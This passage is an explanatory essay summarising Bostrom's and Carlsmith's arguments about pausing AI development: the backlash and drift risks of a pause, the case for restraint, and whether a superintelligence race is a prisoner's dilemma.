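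A badly planned pause can make a later one harder. Bostrom describes how a pause that comes too early could lead people to conclude it was pointless and refuse to support another when it is needed. Something similar could happen if campaigners warned of disaster, nobody listened, and no disaster came. He also worries that a national security exemption would move AI work from companies into secret military programmes with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Some campaigners might become violent, and AI companies might respond to calls for a pause by uniting against them and pushing safety researchers aside. Carlsmith's list of dangers also includes backlash, polarisation and the overhang that could build up during a restriction.

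Bostrom fears that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each year, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they were healthy and had decades left to live. He thinks a permanent pause would be a disaster because humanity would never get the benefits of superintelligence, but people who think nobody will ever be able to align one would see it as the best possible outcome.

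For this reason, Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. It needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But such a pause can last only months when several companies are that close together.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith still thinks people should put serious effort into making restraint possible. Developers need time at each stage to make sure the next systems will be safe. He argues that if critics accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, refusing to prepare for that case amounts to saying "our plan is to die". He thinks restraint is likely to be worthwhile for at least a few years, because a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by only between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to make up for the other dangers.

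He thinks that some advocates, who would keep a ban in place until it is nearly certain that AI is safe, overlook the dangers that continue in the meantime. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no restriction is likely to hold well enough to prevent it forever.

Carlsmith argues that a race to build superintelligence need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, although people often assume it is. In his invented example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. You would want to race against a rival who was racing, but if the rival held back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Both countries could therefore prefer to go slowly, as long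 as each trusted the other to do the same.

That result depends on slower development being safer. Suppose instead that superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk whenever somebody builds it. A country that expects someone to build it eventually would then do better by going first, because it would face the same risk and have more control over the future if things went well. Its main remaining reason to wait would be the extra years of life before facing that risk, and its government would have to value those years more than winning the race.
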